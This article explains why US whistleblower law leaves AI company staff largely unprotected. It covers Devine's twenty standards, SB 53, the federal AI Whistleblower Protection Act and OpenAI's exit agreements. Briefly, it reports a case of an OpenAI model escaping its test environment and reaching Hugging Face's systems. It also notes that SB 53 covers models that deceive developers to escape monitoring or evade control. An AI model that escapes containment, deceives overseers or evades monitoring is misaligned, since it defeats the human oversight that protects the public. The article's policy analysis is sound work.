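# Tom Devine on why US whistleblower law leaves AI company insiders unprotected

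## Devine's argument and the standards behind it

A whistleblower is a person who discloses wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from retaliating against a disclosure through dismissal, demotion, threats, lawsuits or other harm. In the United States, most of these laws protect a worker only if the report concerns illegal conduct. Many of the risks that worry people inside AI companies involve no illegal conduct, because legislators have written few rules against them. The employees who see a danger first can therefore lose their jobs for describing it, and their dismissal may be legal.

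*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives an example. Suppose a company's own tests show that a model will give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon once the user gets around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests takes the results to the government. California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI regards as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies, does not cover that employee unless the release violated a law or regulation. California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers.

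Tom Devine is legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit law firm in Washington that defends whistleblowers and campaigns for laws to protect them. He joined it in 1979, two years after its founding. According to *Tom Devine*, his author biography on the law and policy site Just Security, he has helped more than 7,000 whistleblowers and has been a leader in campaigns to pass or defend 34 national or international whistleblower laws. His published standards call for protecting anyone who reports a serious danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. He wrote them for governments and international bodies, years before AI laboratories became a subject of whistleblower law. His colleagues and allies have since publicly applied them to AI companies.

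### Why private employees start without protection

Most Americans in private companies are employed at will, which means their employer may dismiss them at any time and for any reason unless a law or contract forbids it. Whistleblower laws are one such exception, but LawAI explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default.

Congress has instead made exceptions one industry at a time. It began in 1970 with a clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, and later wrote separate provisions for nuclear power, airlines, railways, trucking, food and finance. Federal employees have a separate law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. *Are whistleblowing laws working?* (Feinstein, Devine and colleagues, 2021) traces the pattern to the committee structure of Congress. The paper gives two different totals, about 60 federal whistleblower laws in one passage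 and some 106 statutes in a footnote.

AI has no provision of this kind. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M University, explained in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* (2024) that the United States has no general law regulating technology, and that existing whistleblower protections are part of laws on other subjects. Employees can sometimes use those protections. Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's handling of hate speech and of harm to children, relied on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, by claiming that the company had misled its investors. Geoffrey Rapp of the University of Toledo said in TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* that an AI worker might be protected for reporting that a company lied to investors about a catastrophic risk, but not for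 reporting the risk itself.

The best reason to doubt that AI employees are as exposed as Devine argues is another exception, made by state courts. In most states an employer may not fire a worker for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer in Washington, told TechTarget in June 2024 that about 45 states, including California, recognise such a rule, and that an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe should qualify for protection without proving any violation. But judges develop this doctrine case by case, and LawAI points out that employees often cannot predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether a court will apply it. Kohn was less optimistic that November, when he told Bloomberg Tax that courts would be reluctant to act where Congress had not and that the "vast majority" of issues raised by a developing technology would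 not be covered. Employees must decide whether to speak before any court rules on their case, so a protection this uncertain probably leads few to speak who would otherwise stay silent.

### What Devine's organisation has said about AI companies

In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of leading AI companies made the same argument in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, they objected that existing protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concern them remain unregulated. Dana Gold, then senior counsel at the Government Accountability Project, agreed that week. She told TechTarget that workers at privately held companies like OpenAI were "very vulnerable legally", because no single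 law protects private-sector employees for reporting the full range of serious abuses. She thought a legislative remedy was unlikely and suggested that the industry adopt professional ethics standards like those that bind engineers and doctors, with a promise in employment contracts not to retaliate.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a remedy, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The Government Accountability Project and 21 other groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill. They argued that employees and insiders, more than regulators, have been the first to warn about new technologies. In a passage published by Grassley's office, they also said that these disclosures often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

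The organisation also signed Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter of 2 December 2025 to the leaders of Congress. It opposes preemption, meaning a federal measure that would override state AI laws. The signatories point out that when a whistleblower law covers only reports of illegality, its reach depends on what other laws prohibit. If Congress overrode the state AI laws without replacing them, employees would keep the right to report violations but would have fewer violations to report. They would also lose SB 53, which protects people who warn of a catastrophic risk even when no law has been broken. The signatories therefore support Grassley's bill but refuse to accept it in exchange for preemption.

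The letter's signatories overstate one of their examples. The family of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide has sued OpenAI over his long exchanges with ChatGPT, and the signatories write that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company. California's general statute does protect reports to a government agency if they concern a violation of some law. An OpenAI employee would have had to find a law that the company was breaking, which is a real obstacle but a smaller one than having no protection. The signatories also acknowledge that nobody knows how many warnings have gone unspoken, and that they "can only assume" the number is large.

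### The twenty standards

Devine judges whistleblower laws against a checklist of twenty requirements. An early version, *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies at Intergovernmental Organizations* (Devine, 2006), applied to bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank and drew on 29 years of his organisation's experience. *International Best Practices for Whistleblower Policies* (Devine and Walden, 2013) extended the checklist to whistleblower policies in general. Both versions call weak laws "cardboard shields" and strong ones "metal shields". The metaphor reflects the claim that a weak law can leave a worker worse off than no law, because the worker relies on it when speaking up, suffers retaliation, and then loses before a tribunal that formally endorses what the employer did.

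The table gives the 2013 version in brief.

| Group | Standard | What the law should do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1. Disclosures | Protect any disclosure that would count as evidence of significant misconduct, whatever its form or audience, with an exception for information that is secret by law or enforceable agreement |
| | 2. Subject matter | Cover illegality, gross waste, mismanagement, abuse of authority, and substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
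| | 3. Refusal | Protect workers who decline an order that they reasonably believe to be illegal |
| | 4. Spillover | Protect people who assist a whistleblower, who are about to speak, or whom the employer wrongly suspects |
| | 5. People | Include contractors, temporary staff, volunteers and job applicants |
| | 6. Anonymity | Provide reliable channels for confidential reports |
| | 7. Harassment | Ban threats and passive measures, such as refusing a promotion, as well as dismissal |
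| | 8. Gag orders | Override company rules and nondisclosure agreements that conflict with the right to disclose |
| | 9. Support | Make workers aware of their rights and give them access to legal help |
| Forum | 10. Day in court | Give the whistleblower a normal hearing, with witnesses, before an independent decision-maker |
| | 11. Alternatives | Offer arbitration by a neutral person whom both sides choose |
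| Rules of proof | 12. Burdens | Ask the worker to show that the disclosure contributed to the employer's decision, then demand strong proof from the employer that it would have acted anyway |
| | 13. Deadlines | Allow at least six months to file a claim, and preferably a year |
| Relief | 14. Compensation | Make good all direct, indirect and future losses |
| | 15. Interim relief | Help the worker after a preliminary finding, while the case continues |
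| | 16. Legal fees | Have the employer pay them when the worker substantially prevails |
| | 17. Transfer | Let the winner move away from the defeated boss |
| | 18. Accountability | Hold the managers who retaliated personally liable |
| Corrective action | 19. Follow-up | Let the whistleblower comment on the findings, and publish them |
| | 20. Citizen suits | Let whistleblowers and citizens sue over the illegality that a disclosure exposed |

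The second standard bears most directly on AI. It lists "substantial and specific danger" separately from illegality, so a report of danger doesn't have to involve a violation. The Government Accountability Project's definition of a whistleblower takes the same approach, listing five kinds of wrongdoing or danger, of which only the first is a breach of law, rule or regulation. The phrase also appears in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress passed for federal employees in 1989. A scientist at a federal agency can therefore report a serious danger that breaks no law, but a scientist at a private laboratory has no general federal right to do so. Applying the standard to AI companies would extend that right to their employees.

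Devine and Walden similarly say that every minimum concept in the whole list already exists in some statute. That answers the complaint that the standards are utopian, although it doesn't show that any legislature would accept all twenty together. The list has also changed over time. The shortest acceptable deadline rose from three months in 2006 to six in 2013, and by 2021 a requirement that governments publish and review a law's results had replaced citizen suits as the twentieth standard. Losing citizen suits matters little to AI employees, because a suit over illegality is of no use against a danger that is legal.

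### How the standards grade national laws

In 2021 the Government Accountability Project and the International Bar Association used the checklist to grade the whistleblower laws of 48 countries and the European Union's whistleblower directive. Each law received one point for each standard it met. The United States, Australia and the EU directive tied for the highest score, 16 out of 20, followed by Ireland and Serbia with 15. Britain scored 5. Canada, Lebanon and Norway scored 1, though Feinstein and colleagues add that Norway's ordinary labour law already gives workers strong rights.

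The United States' top mark is consistent with the complaint that its AI employees have no protection, because its 16 points in effect score the protection of federal employees. The study cites the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers only federal employees, for all sixteen points, and it cites no other American law for five of them, including interim relief. For the other eleven, it also cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers publicly traded corporations, and for most of those it cites a statute for government contractors. The study even withheld the point for access to court because federal employees lack it, although many corporate laws grant it. None of the three laws protects an engineer at an AI company with no public shareholders and no government contract.

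The grades also depend a good deal on judgement. In *Prince Edward Island Public Interest Disclosure and Whistleblower Protection Act*, Devine and Feinstein (2021) assessed a Canadian provincial law and found that it partly met three of the twenty standards. Some of the failures are clear, since the law protects only current employees and gives them no access to court. The mark for its deadline is more debatable. The province allows a year to complain of retaliation, which the international checklist calls preferable, but the assessors marked the law down because other injury claims there get two years. The graders are also advocates, and Devine campaigned for many of the American laws in question. But the *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, compiled by the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a non-partisan office of Congress, also defines protected disclosures by threats to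 the public interest.

Feinstein and colleagues then asked whether laws that look good on paper help whistleblowers. They searched for retaliation rulings in 37 countries and found none in 22. In the rest, whistleblowers won 80 of the 379 cases that tribunals decided on the merits, or 21 per cent. In the United States, federal employees won 7 of 65 such cases in a year, about 11 per cent, and private employees won 5 of 16. Including cases that failed on procedure lowers the US rates to 7 per cent for federal employees and 17 per cent for private employees.

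Whistleblowers do not win more often under laws with higher scores. British whistleblowers won about 14 per cent of their cases under a law that scored 5, twice the rate of American federal employees under one that scored 16. Romania scored 3, and all six of its whistleblowers won. These samples are too small to rank countries, and they leave out settlements, which may be where a strong law helps most. The US Labor Department's retaliation investigators upheld fewer than 3 per cent of complaints in their formal findings for fiscal year 2018, but 19.6 per cent of workers got some relief when settlements are included.

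## What may be reported, and who is protected

Suppose a researcher who tests new models before release at a large AI company in California comes to believe that the safety tests would miss dangerous abilities. The company has broken no law, followed its published safety plan, and made no false statements. When managers do nothing, the researcher reports the concern to a government agency, and the company fires the researcher for it.

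The table runs this invented case through each law. For New York's law, assume that the researcher works there instead.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the report must concern | Does it protect the researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Illegality, or a substantial and specific danger | No, because the employer is private |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts | Mainly staff of companies subject to securities law | Securities violations and related fraud | No, because nobody misled investors |
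| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Employees | A violation of any law or regulation | No, because there was no violation |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Only if the flaw in the tests points to a catastrophe |
| New York Labor Law § 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Illegality, or a substantial and specific danger | Probably, if the danger is specific enough |
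| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | A violation of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Probably, on the same condition |

### Securities law and the general state laws

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after the Enron scandal and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell note that both laws generally protect reports of unlawful activity. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* adds that AI staff can use Dodd-Frank to report securities violations at publicly traded companies and at companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees may struggle to tell whether a safety problem qualifies. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Bloomberg Tax that a potential whistleblower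 doesn't want to "take a guess" at whether an issue is financial enough.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The listing brings its staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, which already covered staff at Google and Meta. Anthropic's staff can now claim protection for reporting what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders or a breach of the Commission's rules. If Anthropic told shareholders that it tested whether each model could help with biological weapons, an employee who knew it had skipped those tests could claim protection for reporting the deception. Sarbanes-Oxley would not help the researcher in the invented case, because that company has deceived nobody. But a listed company must regularly describe its risks to investors, and staff can check those descriptions against what they know.

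California's § 1102.5 covers a much wider range of violations, since it applies to any federal, state or local law. It also protects a researcher who reasonably but wrongly believes that the company has broken a rule, but not one who warns of a danger while correctly understanding that the company's conduct is legal.

In New York, the researcher would need to reasonably believe that the company's activity posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the New York standard covers significant harm to even one person. The requirement that the danger be specific is harder to meet, because inadequate tests leave a company not knowing what its model can do, which isn't yet a specific danger. The researcher would have a stronger claim if they reported that an earlier version gave usable help with growing a pathogen and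 that the new tests don't check for it, rather than only that there were too few tests.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that most states protect only reports of illegality, and describe New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception because, as LawAI points out, it protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger. Most of the companies building the most advanced models have their headquarters in California, where protection for reports of danger depends on SB 53.

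### SB 53 and warnings of catastrophe

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies seldom publish how much computing they used, and that January LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), creates a special right for a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such an employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law.

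A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
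- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Commentators disagree about how broad the definition of a covered employee is. San Francisco Public Press reported that it excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff. LawAI thinks it probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and might extend to anyone who works on information security. The statute supports LawAI on rank, because the definition depends on an employee's responsibilities and doesn't require seniority. A junior engineer who runs safety tests is assessing risk and should qualify, as should the researcher in the invented case. An engineer with no safety duties who notices a danger probably doesn't. Courts will have to decide the cases in between.

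SB 53 applies before or after harm occurs, as Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told San Francisco Public Press. The newspaper was wrong to report that the law offers no protection before harm except to someone who accurately predicts a catastrophe. The special right depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns foreseeable harm, and the employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" do involve harm that has already happened, but that term determines which employees have the right and which events companies must report to the state.

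The criticism that the threshold is too high is better founded. LawAI objects that nobody can easily calculate how many people a new kind of risk might kill, and that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Several serious dangers also fall outside the three listed routes. An employee could not use the special right to warn that a model gave excellent instructions for bombing a crowd with conventional explosives, or that a person could direct it to carry out a devastating cyberattack. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they occurred separately, so the right would probably not cover a warning that a chatbot was encouraging users to kill themselves.

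The researcher's protection therefore depends on which harms the tests would miss. SB 53 protects the warning if there is good reason to think that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if the tests are careless about smaller or different harms.

### How new duties create new violations

SB 53 also helps employees indirectly by imposing new legal duties on AI companies. An employee who reports a breach of those duties is reporting illegality, which § 1102.5 already protects without requiring the employee to show that 50 people might die. This protection covers every employee, including those with no responsibility for safety, because SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report violations.

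The most important duty requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If the plan in the invented case had promised a review by outside experts and the company had skipped it, the researcher's complaint about inadequate tests would have been a report of a violation. The same would be true if the company had made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

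Other duties apply to frontier developers of any size. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident is reportable even without an injury if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a company kept such an incident from the state, any employee could report it.

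These duties narrow the gap Devine describes, but they don't close it in the invented case, because the company kept its promises. SB 53 lists the subjects a safety plan must address but sets no minimum standard for the tests. A company can therefore promise little from the start, or weaken its plan later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and either choice leaves its employees with fewer violations to report.

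California's expert working group on AI came close to recommending a similar limit for whistleblowers in general. According to LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the group's draft seemed to protect warnings about public safety only if a company had violated its own policies. LawAI called this "a highly unusual limitation" and advised against it. Under such a rule, staff at companies with the weakest safety policies could have the least protection.

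### Could a court protect the researcher anyway?

Even if none of these statutes applies, the researcher might still sue under the public-policy exception that Stephen Kohn relies on. LawAI gives Kohn's view some support, noting that whistleblowing often qualifies for the exception when it improves public safety.

The difficulty is showing that the policy exists, because California's courts require it to be grounded in a constitution, statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said he had lost his job for objecting to the shipment of defective aircraft parts. The state's Supreme Court let him sue because federal aviation regulations expressed a public policy favouring safe aircraft. An AI researcher has far fewer safety regulations to cite.

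SB 53 may now supply part of what was missing. California's legislature declared in the law's opening section that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A dismissed researcher could cite that declaration as public policy and add that SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, but could still lose. The company would answer that the legislature considered how far to protect warnings about lawful dangers and chose to protect a narrow group of employees and set a high threshold.

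Other lawyers are more doubtful than Kohn was in June 2024. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes existing protections, including judge-made ones, as generally limited to reports of violations. Kohn's own firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, now urges Congress to act, arguing in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that AI insiders have no explicit safeguards. The doctrine is also narrower than most whistleblower statutes because in many states it covers only dismissal, so an employer can still demote or threaten an employee.

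### Contractors, applicants and people whose job is to report

Devine's standards also cover people who are not employees. This matters in AI because companies often hire outsiders for "red-teaming", deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. If the researcher were a contractor rather than an employee, § 1102.5 and SB 53 would probably not protect them. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, suggest that a good lawyer might get certain contractors covered by SB 53. The most likely way is to persuade a court that someone who works full-time for one company is really its employee.

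Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. San Francisco Public Press traced their removal to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, and found that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that protecting too many people might lead to more abuse of the protections and that the companies had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. But adding contractors on the same terms would not have allowed them to publish anything, because SB 53 protects only reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company. It also exempts those reports from public-records requests.

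The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* comes closer to Devine's standard. It covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. Former staff need this because an old employer can still blacklist them, which the bill forbids. Its definition of an employer, however, is someone who pays a person for work. That leaves out several groups:

- **Unpaid testers.** Sayidali and colleagues point out that companies rely on outside researchers, including unpaid academics, and can cut off their access to a model after an inconvenient finding.
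- **Job applicants.** A company that rejects a candidate for having warned about a previous employer has never paid that person, so the bill would not apply to it.
- **Evaluation firms.** The bill would stop a testing firm from punishing its own employees. It probably would not stop an AI company from ending the firm's contract, because it protects "individuals". For this reason Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, recommend that legislators write "persons", a term that can include organisations.

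The bill also lacks some of the protections in Devine's standards. It covers people who testify or assist in an official investigation, but it doesn't expressly protect a colleague who helps a whistleblower in other ways, or someone the company wrongly suspects of being a whistleblower. An employee who refused to carry out an illegal order would also have to rely on other laws for protection.

Safety researchers routinely report flaws as part of their job, which lawyers call "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that such a person was merely doing the job and so never became a whistleblower. Devine's first standard, which protects a disclosure whatever its form or audience, would defeat that argument if applied to AI companies. The bill protects information given to a supervisor and makes no exception for routine reports, so a court could well reach the same result.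 An explicit sentence in the bill would remove the doubt, which matters most for people whose job is to find dangerous flaws.

### What the federal bill would change

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law or a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to occur in any particular way. The researcher would need to reasonably believe that such a danger existed and that the company had failed to deal with it. As in New York, complaining only that the tests were inadequate might not be enough.

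A recent incident shows how the federal bill differs from SB 53. According to Sayidali and colleagues, an OpenAI model undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government would have had SB 53's special right only if they reasonably expected an escape to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Under the federal bill, a substantial and specific danger to the public would have been enough.

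The bill is narrower than California's law in one respect, because it doesn't count a breach of state law as an AI violation. An employee who reported that a company had ignored its SB 53 plan would also need to show a danger or a federal violation. Ganz and Koch recommend covering both state and federal law.

Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It has a companion in the House, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Panel Highlights Growing Need for Whistleblower Protections Amid AI Boom*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The original bill already covered contractors, though they credit the amendment with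 adding that protection.

Other proposals could help or harm AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues say the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, contains its own whistleblower protections. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, possibly including SB 53, depending on the final wording, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December Trahan had also proposed a revised FRONTIER Act, which would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

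In August 2026 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still awaiting a vote, and by early December there was no report that Congress had enacted it, on its own or through the defence bill. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

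## Secrecy agreements, anonymity and whom insiders may tell

An AI employee whose warning meets every condition of these laws may still have signed a contract to keep quiet. Under Devine's standards, the law should hide a whistleblower's identity from people who might retaliate and stop employers from using secrecy rules to suppress the warning.

### Protecting the whistleblower's identity

Nobody knows who made an anonymous report, whereas the recipient of a confidential report knows who the whistleblower is and must not tell. Devine and Feinstein say anonymity requires the best available technology against surveillance. For confidential reports, they would require the whistleblower's written consent before the recipient reveals their name or any identifying information, because a fact that only a few people know is easy to trace to its source. Devine and Feinstein also ask for advance notice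 when the law requires exposure, since courts can still compel a whistleblower to testify. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds sets the same conditions of consent and notice.

At AI companies, the rule on identifying information may matter more than the rule on names. If five people ran a safety test, a report that quotes the result narrows the possible sources to those five, even if it names no one.

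SB 53 requires the larger frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must send the person monthly updates on its investigation, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Ganz and Koch recommend that the channel also be independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control, but SB 53 requires only a "reasonable" process.

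In *Lessons Learned from 45 Years Working with Whistleblowers*, Devine writes that an internal reporting channel can spread respect for whistleblowers' rights through an organisation, but can also be a trap, because an employer acting in bad faith learns of the threat early and can "kill the messenger before the truth gets out". He would therefore require the channel to be independent, with trained full-time staff who have no conflicts of interest, report directly to the head of the organisation and are themselves protected from retaliation. He also advises anonymous whistleblowers to have a backup plan in case someone identifies them.

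### Gag orders and the federal notice

Devine and Walden cite the anti-gag statute as a model for their ban on gag orders. Congress has included the statute in its spending laws every year since 1988. It bars federal agencies from spending money to enforce a nondisclosure agreement against their employees unless the agreement states that it doesn't override employees' rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections.

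Congress put this rule into permanent law in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. POGO's *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide for federal employees, credits the Act to a thirteen-year campaign by a coalition that includes Devine's organisation, the Government Accountability Project. The notice is useful because employees read about their rights in the same document that tells them to keep secrets. Private AI companies have no general duty to include such a notice. The Government Accountability Project is also seeking to extend anti-gag protection in securities law, according to its *Legislative Initiatives*.

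### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's agreements had the opposite effect of such a notice, since they forbade departing employees even to mention that the agreements existed. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI insiders, traces the practice to 2017. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company. If they refused to sign, or later broke the promise, they risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned.

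Equity gives AI companies unusual power over their staff. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent in equity. Employees of a private company often cannot sell their stake until the company arranges a sale, so they may have most of their savings tied up in it when they leave.

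Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign, giving up equity that made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still bound him.

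On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreements in Vox. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for reclaiming it. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. In a memo to current and former staff, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the non-disparagement obligation was mutual. AIWI counts five people who have publicly confirmed their release. A LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 may have signed the agreements.

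The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June. Eleven of its thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six of them, including four who still worked at OpenAI, remained anonymous. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks;
- to create an anonymous process for raising concerns;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
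- not to retaliate against staff who make risk-related confidential information public after other processes have failed.

On 1 July, anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nicodemus reports in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that they alleged the company's agreements discouraged reports of securities violations, made staff give up whistleblower awards, and required them to tell the company about contacts with regulators. Senator Grassley told The Washington Post, which broke the story, that the agreements appeared to have "a chilling effect" (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The Commission has announced no action in response.

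That October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and recognises the right to report to government agencies. AIWI doubts that the promise against retaliation is legally binding. Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones. These changes are voluntary. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, and that any other AI company could propose similar terms.

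### Existing limits on secrecy agreements

The employees' complaint relied on the Commission's Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Commission. Imposing a silencing agreement can break the rule even if it silences nobody. Sayidali and colleagues report that the Commission brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

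The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who had no notice of it. The immunity doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract.

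Neither rule does much to protect someone who warns about a lawful danger. The researcher in the invented case had no violation to report. A state court might still refuse to enforce the contract, as Bullock and Arnold note, but the threat of a lawsuit could be enough to keep the researcher quiet. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found in March 2026 that sweeping nondisclosure agreements deter reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this.

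SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making the reports the law protects, including reports of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It also requires developers to inform covered employees of their rights. This comes close to Devine's standard, but only for the narrow set of employees and dangers that SB 53 covers.

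The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people. It provides that no "contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment" can waive or alter the rights it creates. Gitau and colleagues object that this provision helps only employees who know their rights and are willing to fight for them. Using Rule 21F-17 as a model, they propose a ban on imposing any agreement that an employee could reasonably read as forbidding a protected report.

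The OpenAI case supports the proposed ban. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, before he had made any disclosure that the bill would protect. The bill forbids retaliation for providing information, so it might not stop a company from giving other departing employees the same choice. Even under the proposed ban, a company could still pay former staff not to criticise it in public, as long as the agreement clearly exempted protected reports.

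### Managers, regulators, Congress and the press

The right to speak also depends on the audience. The table shows whom a person may tell under each law, assuming the subject of the report qualifies.

| Law | Managers | Government agencies | Congress | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal employees) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a statute forbids release or the information is classified |
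| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes | Federal | Yes | No |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | If it is holding an inquiry | No |
| SB 53's special right | Yes | State attorney general and federal authorities | Unclear | No |
| New York Labor Law § 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after trying to tell the employer | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | Federal | Yes | No |

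Federal employees have the widest choice of whom to tell. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. The government had fired him for revealing sensitive security information, but the Court held that no statute prohibited the disclosure. An engineer at a private AI company who told a reporter about an equally serious danger would have no protection under any of the other laws in the table.

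Devine's writings differ somewhat on how far a right to go public should extend. His 2013 standards protect disclosure to any audience unless the information is secret by law or enforceable agreement. Even then, the whistleblower should be able to tell the organisation's leaders, law enforcement or legislators. The 2021 assessment with Feinstein is more cautious, describing current practice as protecting immediate public disclosure only in exceptional circumstances, when it is necessary to prevent serious harm or address serious misconduct. In his later *Lessons Learned*, Devine again says that rights should apply regardless of audience.

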